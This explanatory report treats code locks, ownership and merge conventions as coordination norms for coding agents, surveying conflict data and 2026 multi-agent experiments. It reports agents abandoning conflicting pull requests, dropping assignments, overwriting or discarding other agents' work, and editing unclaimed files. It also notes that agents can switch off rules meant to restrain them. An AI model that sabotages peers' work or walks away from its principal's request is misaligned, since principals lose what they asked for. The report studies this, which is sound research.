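# Code ownership, locking and merge conventions as coordination norms for coding agents

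## How do many programmers change the same code at once?

Version control systems store successive versions of a program's files and let several people change them without losing each other's work. Programmers have added locks on files, owners for parts of a project, branches that accept only checked changes, and queues that test changes before they go in. People designed these tools and conventions for other people, but coding agents now work under them too. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little or no human help. Its principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it carries out. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) cites a collection of more than 932,000 changes that agents proposed to 116,211 projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code.

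Agents that share code can fail in two ways. Interference means that an agent overwrites, reverts, blocks or breaks another agent's work, by accident or on purpose. Withdrawal means that an agent drops its task or avoids shared code because another agent is there, leaving its principal's request unmet. A good convention would prevent both, so it can't prevent interference simply by making agents withdraw.

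### Repositories, branches and pull requests

A repository holds a project's files together with their history. Each commit in that history is a snapshot of the whole project. In Git, the version control system that most programmers use today, a branch is a chain of commits that can grow without changing other branches. Teams usually treat one branch as the official version of the program. Git creates a branch called "master" in every new repository for this purpose, but according to Git's glossary, the main work is kept there "purely by convention".

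Programmers edit ordinary files on their own disks and then commit the result. In Git, a worktree is one such set of files plus some bookkeeping, and a single repository can have several worktrees, each showing a different branch. Git's manual gives the example of a programmer who is partway through a messy rewrite when the boss demands an urgent fix. The programmer opens a second worktree, makes the fix there, deletes that worktree and returns to the rewrite. The same feature can give each of several agents a private directory, but little besides the files is private. Worktrees of one repository share its branches and, by default, its configuration, and agents in separate worktrees can still interfere with each other through a database or running server that both use.

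A pull request is a proposed set of changes, submitted for checks and review before it joins the main version of the code. GitHub's *About pull requests* says that they "turn a set of code changes into a conversation". Automated tests do much of the checking. They are small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

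### Merging a single line

Suppose a file contains the line `timeout = 30`, which sets how many seconds a program waits for an answer before giving up. Programmers A and B each take a copy. A changes the 30 to 60, while B leaves that line alone and edits something further down. Comparing only the two copies doesn't show whether A raised the number or B lowered it. A three-way merge compares both copies with the version they started from. Where only one copy differs from that version, the merge uses that copy's text, so here it keeps A's 60.

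| Starting version | A's copy | B's copy | Result of the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 60 | 10 | textual conflict |

The last row is a textual conflict, which means two changes that version control cannot combine automatically, usually because they alter the same lines. Git then writes both versions into the file, between marker lines, and leaves the choice to the user. The user can also tell Git in advance to prefer one side in every conflict, or to keep the lines from both. Keeping both can hide a conflict that nobody has settled. Here, the file would read `timeout = 60` and, on the next line, `timeout = 10`. In most programming languages the second line replaces the first value, so A's change has no effect and no warning remains.

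The method compares text line by line, as *Version Control with Subversion, 2nd Edition* (Pilato, Collins-Sussman and Fitzpatrick, 2008) explains for Subversion, an older system than Git. It therefore reports a conflict if A changes the number and B adds a comment at the end of the same line, even though the two changes are compatible. It also misses contradictory changes that A and B make in different files.

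### Locking and merging

The older approach was to forbid simultaneous editing. Under lock, edit, unlock, a programmer reserves a file, changes it and releases it, while others can read it but must wait to change it. Tichy (1995), in *RCS*, describes an influential system of this kind, in use since the early 1980s. With strict locking switched on, RCS rejects a new version of a file from anyone who does not hold the lock on the previous one. A programmer who forgot to take the lock can still claim it afterwards, unless a colleague has already taken it, in which case the two have to negotiate whose changes take precedence. If the lock's holder cannot finish and someone else has an urgent change, that person can store it on a side branch to merge later.

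Waiting for locks slowed large teams. Brian Berliner's paper on CVS (1990) gives the example of the core of the SunOS operating system, which had over a thousand files and many developers, two of whom quite often had good reason to edit the same file. A lock kept everyone else from editing a file until its holder had "finished impeding others' productivity". CVS, which ran on top of RCS, instead let each developer change a private copy. Before storing the result, the developer had to bring the copy up to date, and CVS then merged in whatever others had stored in the meantime and pointed out any conflicts. At Prisma, the company that developed CVS in this form, Berliner found such conflicts "quite rare" and usually easy to resolve. Subversion and Git later adopted the same approach.

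The Subversion manual's chapter *Version Control Basics* makes the case against locks with two imaginary colleagues, Harry and Sally. In the first case, Harry locks a file, forgets about it and goes on holiday, so Sally has to find an administrator to break the lock. In the second, Sally has to wait to edit the bottom of a file while Harry works on the top, although their changes wouldn't overlap. In the third and most serious case, Harry and Sally lock separate files that depend on each other, and their finished edits are incompatible. The program breaks even though both locks worked. Because each of them felt that a lock made their work safe, neither thought to mention the change to the other.

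Merging became more common than locking because people who merge never wait, most of their simultaneous changes do not overlap, and resolving the few that do takes less time than waiting for locks. This explanation rests on practitioners' experience in teams whose members worked at human speed and could talk to one another. According to Subversion's manual, everything comes down to "one critical factor: user communication", and conflicts of every sort increase when users communicate badly.

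Programmers still use locks for files that can't be merged. If two people change the same image, no line-by-line method can combine their changes, and one of them will lose their work, according to the manual for TortoiseSVN, a program for using Subversion. Subversion therefore supports merging and, since version 1.2, file locking as well.

### Enforced rules and conventions

Four mechanisms recur wherever programmers share code.

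- A **lock** reserves a file for one editor until that editor releases it. Some locks make it impossible for others to store a change, while an advisory lock is a posted claim that works only if everyone checks it and respects it.
- A **code owner** is a person or team that a file in the repository lists as reviewer for changes to certain paths. Under the feature that GitHub's *Introducing code owners* (2017) announced, a pull request that touches an owned file automatically sends its owner a request for review.
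- A **protected branch** is a line of development that accepts changes only when set conditions hold, such as an approving review and passing tests. On an unprotected branch, anyone with permission to write to the repository can add a change directly.
- A **merge queue** is a service that tests each change together with those ahead of it and merges it only if the combination passes. Its target is the pair of changes that pass their tests separately and fail together.

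These mechanisms include both rules that software enforces and conventions that work only if people follow them, and a setting often determines which one a team has. GitHub requests a review from the code owner, but it requires the owner's approval before merging only if an administrator has turned on that requirement, according to GitHub's *About code owners*. RCS let users turn strict locking on or off for each file. Git by default refuses to check out the same branch in two worktrees, but a user can override this by adding one word to the command. It is therefore useful to know what happens when someone ignores a rule and who can turn it off. If an agent can turn off a rule meant to restrain it, the rule is a convention in practice, even if the software strictly enforces it for everyone else.

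### Conflicts between changes and between requests

A textual conflict is the mildest kind because the merge stops and somebody has to look. In a semantic conflict, the two changes merge without a textual conflict but do not work together. Xu and colleagues treat the easier cases separately as build conflicts, in which the merged code no longer compiles or fails an automatic analysis of its structure. In their example, one change makes a function require an additional input, while the other adds a call to that function in its old form. Each change is correct alone, but the compiler reports an error when the merged code is compiled.

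In the harder kind of conflict, the merged code compiles but behaves incorrectly. Suppose A starts measuring the timeout in milliseconds, changing 30 to 30,000 and correcting every place that uses it. Meanwhile, B writes a new function in another file that reads the timeout as seconds. The merge is clean and the program compiles, but B's function waits for more than eight hours. According to Subversion's manual, no system can detect semantic conflicts like this, which is true of version control alone. An automated test can expose one if it exercises both changes in the merged code, but the tests A and B each ran on their own copies could not have done so.

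All of these are relations between finished changes. Whether a good outcome exists at all depends on how the requests behind those changes relate to each other. Many requests are unrelated. For example, if one developer wants a new version number and another wants a limit on stored data, both edits can be made. When requests do interact, there are three cases.

Complementary requests succeed together only if the agents agree on an interface, the form in which one part of a program passes information to another. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, give an example in which two edits merge without conflict but the program fails, because one agent wrote a lookup function that returns a list and the other wrote code that expects a dictionary (a table of names and values).

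Colliding requests need different edits to the same code, but a suitable design can meet both. Suppose one developer asks for sorting that ignores capitalization and another asks for sorting in descending order. Two agents may each replace the same sorting command with a version that serves only their own request, even though one command could do both. Mediratta and colleagues call such requests "contradictory", which is slightly misleading because they included a pair in their test set only after finding a solution that satisfied both requests.

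Goals are incompatible when at most one of them can succeed, whatever the design. In an experiment from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language. No arrangement of the code could satisfy all three. Anthropic also describes these agents' objectives as "contradictory", so it uses the same word for a problem that good engineering can solve and one that it cannot.

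You can't tell from the text of a conflict whether the requests merely collide or the goals are incompatible. In the last row of the table, A's principal may want 60 seconds because large uploads take that long, and B's may want 10 so that a dead server shows up quickly. If so, the requests merely collide, because separate settings for uploads and everything else would satisfy both. If both principals insist on a single limit for every connection, their goals are incompatible and one will have to give way. The merge prints the same two lines in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what each principal wanted and why.

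### What is different about coding agents

Agents differ most visibly from human programmers in their speed. When Anthropic set groups of 80 agents to build a computer game for twelve hours, the groups running two of its older models opened 876 and 980 pull requests, more than one a minute. People cannot review code at that rate, and there is little time for habits such as asking a colleague before editing a file.

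Agents are also alike. Xu and colleagues found 580,913 pairs of agent-written pull requests that were open in the same repository at the same time, and in 99.5% of them both came from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex. Two copies of one product may serve different people and run different versions of a model, so the figure is only a rough guide to how similarly they behave. Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents that started a project together on the same model created a branch with exactly the same name. Human colleagues often stay out of each other's way by accident, because they start in different places and name things differently. Copies of one model are less likely to do so, though Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to differ more than its own did, because their instructions and histories vary more.

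Often an agent does not know that another is working on the same code, so it cannot follow the advice to communicate. Many multi-agent systems have a central planner that splits one job into compatible parts. Mediratta and colleagues contrast this with a large project in which separate developers each send an agent to do separate work. In such a project, nobody has seen all the requests. A planner could in principle collect them, but in a big codebase it would have to gather requests from thousands of people before any work began, and everyone would depend on it.

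Finally, each agent may answer to a different principal. Version control leaves a textual conflict to human judgement, assuming that Harry will resolve it "perhaps after a discussion with Sally". A coding agent can edit the conflicting lines as easily as Harry could, but it has read only its own principal's request. When it picks 60 over 10, it also decides, without being asked, what another agent's principal will get.

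## How often do coding agents collide, and how do they respond?

The best field data on agents' conflicts come from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that five products opened on GitHub: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. Xu and colleagues studied a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) uses the same subset and dates the pull requests to between 24 December 2024 and 30 July 2025. Even the newest is sixteen months old, and stronger models have come out since.

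### Pull requests that are open together

Xu and colleagues counted two pull requests as concurrent if both were ever open in the same repository at the same time. By that test, 26,691 of the 33,596 pull requests (79.4%) were concurrent with another agent's. They came from 1,129 repositories, 40.2% of the total. When the researchers extended each pull request's open period by a week at both ends, the share of concurrent pull requests rose to 95.0%.

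These figures overstate how crowded the repositories were. Russo found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. Others stayed open for a long time, and a pull request that nobody closed counts as open until the data end, so it overlaps with every later one even if its agent stopped work months earlier. "Another agent" also usually means another run of the same product, perhaps for the same person. The ten busiest repositories accounted for 91.4% of all concurrent pairs, and only 122 repositories had a pair from two different products.

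Few of these agents edited the same files. In October, the same three researchers used the data again in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), comparing the lists of changed files for 577,045 concurrent pairs. They found that 7.38% of the pairs had a file in common. In a third of those, the only shared files were configuration, documentation and similar files outside the program's source code.

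### Replaying the merges

Xu and colleagues measured conflicts directly by merging the two branches of a pair in Git and recording whether it reported a textual conflict. They drew one same-product pair from each of 625 repositories and one cross-product pair from each of the 122 that had any, so that the busiest repositories would not dominate. Of these 747 pairs, 716 still had the commits needed to redo the merge. Git reported a conflict in 119 of 601 same-product pairs (19.8%) and in 48 of 115 cross-product pairs (41.7%).

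Most of the conflicts were in program source, which made up 84.4% of the conflicted files. Git also reports how each conflict arose:

| What the two agents did | Share of conflicts |
|---|---|
| Both edited the same part of a file | 57.6% |
| One edited a file that the other deleted or moved away | 26.8% |
| Both created a file with the same name but different contents | 15.1% |
| Other | 0.5% |

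So about 42% of the conflicts were over whether a file should exist, or over two versions of a new file. Choosing between two lines, as in the timeout example, can't settle these conflicts. If one agent has deleted a file as unneeded and another has just improved it, somebody has to find out whether the project still needs it.

Subramanian and colleagues no longer conclude from the gap between 19.8% and 41.7% that agents from different companies conflict more than copies of one product do. Repositories that attract several products may differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers looked at the 60 repositories that had a usable pair of each type. There, 17 same-product pairs (28.3%) and 26 cross-product pairs (43.3%) conflicted. If the type of pair made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Some products also conflict more than others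 whatever they are paired with, and from this alone one would expect a rate of 37.4% among the cross-product pairs. Russo found no sign that mixing products increases conflicts with the main version of the code. The rate was 30.8% in repositories that several products worked on and 31.2% in those with only one. However, the number of products is a poor measure of how many agents are at work, since one product can run many copies through a single account.

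A more serious problem is that the replay can count two agents as conflicting when their own edits don't conflict. In 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs (47.3%), the two pull requests had changed no files in common. Suppose agent A starts on Monday and edits the payments file. On Wednesday somebody else merges a change to that file into the main branch. Agent B starts on Thursday from the updated main branch, which includes Wednesday's change, and edits only the login page. A three-way merge of the two agents' branches compares both with Monday's version, so Git reports a conflict between A's edit and Wednesday's change to the payments file, even though B never touched that file.

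Subramanian and colleagues checked this explanation by applying each agent's own edits to a clean copy of the common starting version and merging again. They could do this for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 merged cleanly, so more than a quarter of the conflicts in the sample did not come from the two agents' own edits. The replay also undercounts conflicts, because it neither compiles nor runs the merged code and so misses every semantic conflict. The 19.8% is therefore a rough measure of how often two branches fail to merge, but a poor measure of how often two agents damage each other's work.

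### Conflicts with the main branch

In *AGENTICFLICT*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tested whether pull requests would merge without conflict into their base branch, the branch each one proposes to change. They started with all 932,791 pull requests in AIDev and kept the 142,652 that were still open or had closed without merging. For closed pull requests, they used the base branch as it stood at closing. Git could replay the merge for 107,026 pull requests, of which 29,609 (27.67%) conflicted.

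| | Xu and colleagues | Ogenrwot and Businge |
|---|---|---|
| What Git merges | Two agents' pull requests with each other | One pull request with its base branch |
| Pull requests included | Merged and unmerged | Unmerged only |
| Replays | 716 pairs | 107,026 pull requests |
| Conflict rate | 19.8% same product, 41.7% cross-product | 27.67% |

The 27.67% is not a rate of collision between agents, because a pull request may conflict with changes made by people, or by the same agent an hour earlier. It also leaves out some collisions that agents resolve. Suppose agents A and B change the same timeout while the base branch still has the original 30. The two pull requests conflict with each other, but each would merge cleanly into the base branch until the other is merged. If A's is merged first, B's then conflicts with the base branch. The case stays in AgenticFlict if B gives up, but drops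 out if B resolves the conflict and merges, because AgenticFlict has no merged pull requests.

Ogenrwot and Businge left out merged pull requests because Git keeps no record of conflicts that somebody resolved before the merge. This has a large effect on the rate. The 29,609 conflicts are 27.67% of the pull requests they replayed but only about 3% of the collection they started from. As a rate for all agent pull requests, the first figure is probably too high, because conflicts can themselves prevent a merge, and the second is too low, because it misses the resolved conflicts.

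Larger pull requests conflicted more often. The rate was 9.9% among the smallest, which typically changed two lines, and nearly 30% among those that typically changed 25 lines, then levelled off at about a third for larger ones. Rates also ranged from about 15% for Copilot to about 32% for Codex, but this comparison does not control for differences in the repositories and tasks each product received.

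### Do people collide less?

No published study appears to answer this. The nearest human figure comes from *An empirical investigation into merge conflicts and their effect on software quality* (Brindescu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019), which found that almost one in five merges conflicted in 143 open-source projects. Its similarity to the 19.8% for same-product agents means little, because Brindescu and colleagues counted merges that developers actually made, while Xu and colleagues counted merges between pairs of open pull requests, whose branches few developers would ever combine directly.

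In *ConE*, Maddila, Nagappan and colleagues (2021) studied half a year of human developers' bug fixes in six large Microsoft repositories. Of the source files that these fixes changed, 39.1% had edits in two or more pull requests at the same time, even after the researchers excluded the most frequently edited files. In all six repositories, the files with overlapping edits were more likely to need another bug fix soon afterwards. But a percentage of files can't be compared with a percentage of pairs, and an overlapping edit need not be a conflict. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares agents with people directly, but it reports the share of closed pull requests that merged, which was 76.80% for agents and 82.82% for people. Pull requests fail to merge for many reasons besides conflicts.

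A sound comparison would replay human and agent pull requests from the same repositories and months, using the same method. Russo matched the two groups this way to compare waiting times and rejections, but left out conflicts, arguing that nobody can reconstruct the replay for old human pull requests. Ogenrwot and Businge, however, plan to add human pull requests from the same repositories to their collection. Until someone makes this comparison, we can't tell from the field data whether agents conflict more or less than people.

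### What happens after a conflict

Some conflicting pull requests are merged after somebody resolves the conflict. Subramanian and colleagues compared the disputed passages in 162 such conflicts with the repository's final code. They could locate 1,469 passages. The final text exactly matched the later pull request's version in 49.6% of them, the earlier one's in 28.4%, and both versions together in 12.8%. Some passages fit more than one of these descriptions. The remaining 23.8% fit none, so somebody had written something new or combined the two versions in a less mechanical way.

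Some of the 49.6% may be overwriting, but in other cases the later agent may have seen the earlier change and built on it, so that its version accounts for both. The final text doesn't show which happened, or whether a person or an agent made the choice.

Agents can also duplicate each other's work without causing a merge conflict. Subramanian and colleagues found that 79.6% of 6,945 concurrent pairs with nearly identical titles had no changed file in common. If two agents fix the same bug in different places, Git will merge both fixes without reporting a conflict. Maintainers do notice some of these cases. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected agent pull requests by hand and found that 142 duplicated work in another pull request. Ogenrwot and Businge cite a study in which merge conflicts accounted for little more than 1% of rejections. Duplication looks like a more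 common reason for rejection than textual conflict, although the two studies sorted their cases differently, and conflicts may explain some of the 228 pull requests in the hand-sorted sample that closed without meaningful human involvement.

Withdrawal is harder to find in such records, because an agent that gives up early leaves nothing to count. Sarkar (2026) points out in *Before the Pull Request* that an abandoned duplicate may never become a pull request, and that when two agents race to finish a task, only the winner's work appears in the history. Field data can show that agents' changes conflict, but to learn how many agents dropped a task after seeing another at work, researchers need to observe the agents while they work.

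### Building a game with up to 80 agents

In a twelve-hour experiment in August 2026, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based, open-world fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a repository and a message forum. Anthropic ran the experiment with five of its models and three kinds of prompt. The first contained only an instruction to form teams and work together. The second specified the teams, such as programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and required the others to take assignments from it.

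The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at speeds that did not suit human players and had baffling interfaces. But the models worked together in very different ways.

Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, edited the same files as one another. Their pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. In the groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, and both left most of them unmerged. The share that merged fell steeply as the groups grew from 10 agents to 80.

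Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of what they opened, but "only by hardly working together at all", in Anthropic's words. Each agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files and rarely edited other agents' files. Nobody had assigned files, so the agents arrived at something like code ownership by themselves. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model, combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of work on shared files.

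Anthropic measured that last quality with a code-sharing score. For one agent and one file, code sharing is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score is an average across its files, in which each file counts in proportion to how much of it the agent wrote. If the agent wrote a share p₁ of one file, p₂ of the next and so on, then

code sharing = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + …] / [p₁ + p₂ + …]

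If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 30% of another, and others wrote the remaining 10% and 70%, its score is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.30 / 1.2 = 0.25. An agent that works only on its own files scores 0, and one that mostly makes small additions to other agents' files scores close to 1. Anthropic reports the score of the median agent in each group, averaged over the three prompts.

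Because of the weighting, an agent can't get a high score from a few token edits. An agent that wrote all of one file and 1% of each of ten others would score only 0.09. But the score doesn't distinguish cooperation from interference. If an agent writes a file alone and another agent then replaces 70% of it, the first agent's score for that file rises from 0 to 0.7, although it has only lost work. A high merge rate doesn't rule this out, since an agent that starts from the latest version can replace another agent's code without causing a textual conflict. Sonnet 5's result is therefore encouraging but doesn't prove that its agents respected each other's work. Its score was also high only compared with the other models' scores, as code sharing stayed low for all five.

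Agents can also collide before they have written any code. In an early version of this experiment, 18 of the 30 agents chose the same branch name, "mvp-game-loop" (MVP stands for "minimum viable product", a first version that just about works). A shared repository can hold only one branch with that name. When a second agent tries to publish its own, Git normally rejects it, and the agent has to pick another name, combine its work with the first agent's, or force its version through, which would discard the first agent's. The shared name also suggests that the 18 agents had decided to start with the same part of the game. The agents had a forum where they could divide up the work, but it could help only if they consulted it before starting.

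### How a high merge rate can conceal withdrawal

A merge rate is the share of the pull requests opened by agents that merged, so it leaves out work that agents never attempted. A cautious group of agents can therefore have a higher merge rate than a bolder group while completing fewer requests. Suppose each group receives ten requests, four of which require changes to files that other agents are already editing. If the cautious group skips those four, opens six pull requests and merges them all, its merge rate is 100%. If the bolder group attempts all ten and merges eight, its rate is 80%.

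Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview may or may not have behaved like the cautious group. Keeping to separate files is often good engineering, and it counts as withdrawal only if it leaves something a principal asked for undone. The game experiment can't show whether that happened, because the agents shared one broad goal and had no list of separate requests. The quality of the games doesn't help either, since every group's games were poor. Anthropic did see clear withdrawal in its experiment with incompatible goals, where some agents abandoned their assignments.

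The merge rates of the older models are ambiguous in a different way. An agent that abandons a conflicting pull request has withdrawn if nobody else does the work. But if another agent has already merged an equivalent change, the principal's request has still been met and only the effort is lost. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to write down each principal's request before the agents start and test the finished program against all of them, as Mediratta and colleagues did with pairs of requests.

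## Do file locks and claims stop agents overwriting each other?

A lock prevents overwriting if every agent requests it, reads the file only after getting it, and releases it afterwards. In experiments and large projects from 2026, agents often skipped one of these steps. The strictest system prevented interference, but mostly by making agents work one after another.

### Mutual exclusion

Suppose agents A and B work in the same directory, on a settings file with the lines `timeout = 30` and `retries = 3`. A is changing the timeout to 60, and B is changing the retries to 5. Both read the file. A writes it back with 60 and 3. B still has the old text, so it writes the file back with 30 and 5, erasing A's change even though they were editing different lines. A three-way merge would have combined their edits, but no merge happens when agents write directly to the same copy of a file.

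Mutual exclusion means that only one agent at a time can be between reading the file and writing it back:

1. A asks for the lock. Nobody holds it, so the system records A as the holder.
2. B asks for the lock and gets a refusal, so it waits.
3. A reads the file, changes 30 to 60, saves the file and releases the lock.
4. B asks again, gets the lock and reads the file, which now contains 60 and 3.
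5. B saves the file with 60 and 5, then releases the lock.

B must read the file after getting the lock. If it works from a copy it read before A changed the file, it will erase A's change despite holding the lock. A language model can easily make this mistake because the old text is still in its context.

Checking whether a lock is free and taking it must also be a single step. Otherwise, A and B can both check before either takes it, and both will proceed as if they hold it. Similarly, in *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026), two agents announced their claims in a chat at the same moment and neither noticed the conflict. The resulting program passed no tests. Only two runs used chat, and all seven runs with a claiming tool succeeded.

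These steps work only if B asks for the lock. B has to ask under a mandatory lock, such as RCS's strict locking, but can ignore an advisory one. Mandatory locks are hard to impose on coding agents because an agent that can run commands has many ways to change a file, and the lock has to cover them all. Nikolaev (2026) warns in *Claim Plane* that protection weakens when agents can write to files directly instead of going through the program that checks their permissions.

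### Leases and fencing tokens

An agent may crash while holding a lock or forget to release it. A lease avoids this problem by expiring unless its holder renews it. A short lease frees the file soon after a crash, but it may expire while its holder is still working.

Agents are poor judges of that risk. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that Anthropic's Claude has no sense of time and, left alone, will spend hours running tests. It is probably safer for the program that runs the agent to renew the lease, although it may keep renewing it for an agent that is stuck.

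A fencing token is a number that rises with each new lease, so the system can reject writes from a holder whose lease has expired. Suppose agent A gets a ten-minute lease on the settings file, with token 7, and starts a test run that takes twenty minutes. The lease expires, and agent B gets a new one with token 8 and changes the file. When A tries to save its own version with token 7, the system rejects the write because it has already issued token 8. Without the tokens, A would overwrite B's change, even though both agents had obtained their leases properly. Nikolaev's coordination system, Claim Plane, uses fencing tokens.

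Fencing protects B's work, but A may have wasted twenty minutes. Expiry can do more damage when the holder is a running program. *LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2026) describes a system that protects running tasks from other agents, but when a healthy task missed its renewal, the system allowed another agent to break it. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking whether the holder is still working before giving its place to another agent.

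### Deadlock

Suppose A and B each need to change both `orders.py` and `payments.py`:

1. A locks `orders.py`, and B locks `payments.py`.
2. A asks for `payments.py` and waits for B to release it.
3. B asks for `orders.py` and waits for A to release it.

Neither agent will release its first file until it has finished, so both wait forever in a deadlock. Both have followed the rules and neither has overwritten anything, but neither principal gets what they asked for.

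The usual solution is for all agents to lock files in the same order, such as alphabetically. Both then ask for `orders.py` first. One gets it, and the other waits without holding anything the first needs. Leases also break deadlocks, but if both leases expire together and the agents retry in the same way, they can deadlock again.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested five language models on the textbook deadlock problem in *DPBench*. Five agents sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs the forks on both sides to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. When the agents acted simultaneously and couldn't talk, the share of runs that deadlocked ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in only 13% of runs, because they were less likely than copies of one model to all reach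 for the same side.

Gemini's deadlock rate fell to zero in 20 runs when the prompt told even-numbered agents to start with the right fork and odd-numbered agents with the left. These models are about a year old. The test was also strict, because it counted a deadlock as soon as all the agents were stuck, even though any of them could still have put down its fork.

A fixed order is harder to follow in a codebase because agents often discover which files they need as they work. An agent may lock and edit `payments.py` before discovering that it also needs `orders.py`. To follow alphabetical order, it would have to release `payments.py`, lock `orders.py` and then `payments.py`, and check whether its edits still made sense.

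### How likely is a collision?

Cho and Lee give a formula for the risk that locks are meant to remove. If N agents each choose one of K files, the probability that at least two choose the same file is

P = 1 − ∏ (1 − k/K), for k = 0 to N − 1

The first agent can choose any file. The second avoids the first agent's file with probability 1 − 1/K, the third avoids both earlier choices with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that no two agents choose the same file.

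For 2 agents and 5 files, P = 1 − 4/5 = 0.20. For 5 agents and 20 files, P = 1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80), or about 0.42. The larger group has more files per agent but about twice the risk, because ten pairs of agents could collide instead of one. With 20 agents and 100 files, P reaches 0.87. Increasing the number of files in proportion to the number of agents therefore doesn't keep the risk constant.

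The formula assumes that agents choose independently and are equally likely to choose any file, but in real projects some files are chosen more often than others. If agents choose one of the five files half the time and the other four equally often, two agents collide with probability 0.5² + 4 × 0.125², or about 0.31. Copies of one model may also make similar choices, as when 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents picked the same branch name. Cho and Lee therefore treat the formula as a lower bound. It can still overstate the risk for agents with separate assignments.

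The formula also covers only one choice per agent. If two agents each choose one of five files in ten independent rounds, the chance that they collide at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Many of these collisions would be harmless, because two edits to one file often merge cleanly.

### Claiming files in a shared workspace

In AgentRoom, several agents edit one live copy of a project. The software merges their simultaneous edits character by character, so no text disappears. But if two agents insert incompatible versions of a function, both versions stay in the file and the program breaks.

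AgentRoom has a tool for claiming files. When an agent tries to claim a file, the tool either records that agent as the owner or reports that another agent already holds the file. The prompt tells agents to check existing claims, claim each file they plan to create and choose a different file if the tool refuses. Agents can also post messages and see one another's status. Claims are advisory, so an agent can still write to a file it hasn't claimed.

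In the main comparison, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ten minutes to build a financial ledger of at least 15 files. Another copy of the model graded the code's quality from 0 to 1, including how much of the specification it covered. Cho and Lee later ran the programs and counted how many of ten basic functions worked.

| Arrangement | Quality score | Runs graded | Working functions |
|---|---|---|---|
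| Two agents with AgentRoom's claims and messages | 0.669 | 14 | 5.06 |
| Two agents in a shared workspace, told to collaborate but without the tools | 0.588 | 7 | 4.70 |
| Two agents in a shared workspace only | 0.575 | 11 | 4.91 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 | 3.67 |
| Two agents working separately, merged afterwards | 0.456 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Agents handing work on in three phases | 0.333 | 6 | 1.46 |

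AgentRoom's lead over separate work is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). However, if both agents working separately had written a file with the same name, the merge kept the later one and discarded the other, whereas Git would have reported a conflict. The result shows that silently discarding an agent's work is harmful, but not that claims are better than ordinary merging.

The comparison with a shared workspace alone is fairer, but it leaves the benefit uncertain. The samples are small, and the claiming tool was tested together with messages and the prompt. Cho and Lee acknowledge that the tools may have added nothing to the quality score. When they ran the programs, AgentRoom's lead almost disappeared, with 5.06 working functions against 4.91 for the shared workspace alone.

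Agents also often broke the rules without obvious harm. Among 65 AgentRoom runs with usable records, 26 included changes to files that nobody had claimed, and these runs scored higher on average than the others (0.67 against 0.58). This is only a correlation, but one run suggests why strict locks might be worse. A line in a teammate's file was holding up all the tests, and an agent fixed it and then apologised for touching it, a repair that a mandatory lock would have blocked.

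The quality score rose from 0.544 with one agent to 0.669 with two, then fell to 0.553 with three and 0.489 with four. The average number of passing tests peaked with three agents. Messages multiplied as the group grew, but Cho and Lee didn't test whether the extra messages caused the decline.

The strongest result concerns "abandonment", in which an agent gives up early on a hard task and leaves little more than a stub of a program. This happened in 40 of 131 solo runs (31%) but only 5 of 94 paired runs (5%). Abandonment is different from withdrawing because of a peer, which an agent working alone can't do, so these figures don't measure how often agents withdraw.

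Something close to withdrawal happened in one of the logs, from a run with four agents. Two agents claimed the same two files within two seconds of each other, and then both gave up both files. A third agent pointed out the conflict, and one of the first two reclaimed the files. Almost five minutes later, one of the files still didn't exist, so the fourth agent wrote it. The delay did little damage because all four agents were working on the same request. If they had been serving different principals, the instruction to choose another file could have left somebody's request unmet.

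### Locks and repeated work

A lock stops two agents from doing a task at the same time, but not from doing it one after the other. Sarkar measured the difference with grite, a system that stores leases and task records inside Git. The 32 agents were simple scripts, not language models, and they chose from a pool of abstract tasks.

| | No coordination | Leases only | Leases and a record of finished tasks |
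|---|---|---|---|
| Completed work that repeated a finished task | 78% | 64% | 0% |
| Conflicting edits | 410 | 138 | 48 |
| Different tasks finished per round | 2.33 | 3.84 | 8.00 |

With leases alone, agent A can finish a task and release its lease, and agent B can then take the lease and repeat the task. Repeated work fell to zero only when the agents could also see which tasks were finished. That result was almost guaranteed, because the agents were scripts written to skip any task marked as finished. A language model might overlook the record or repeat the work under a different task name.

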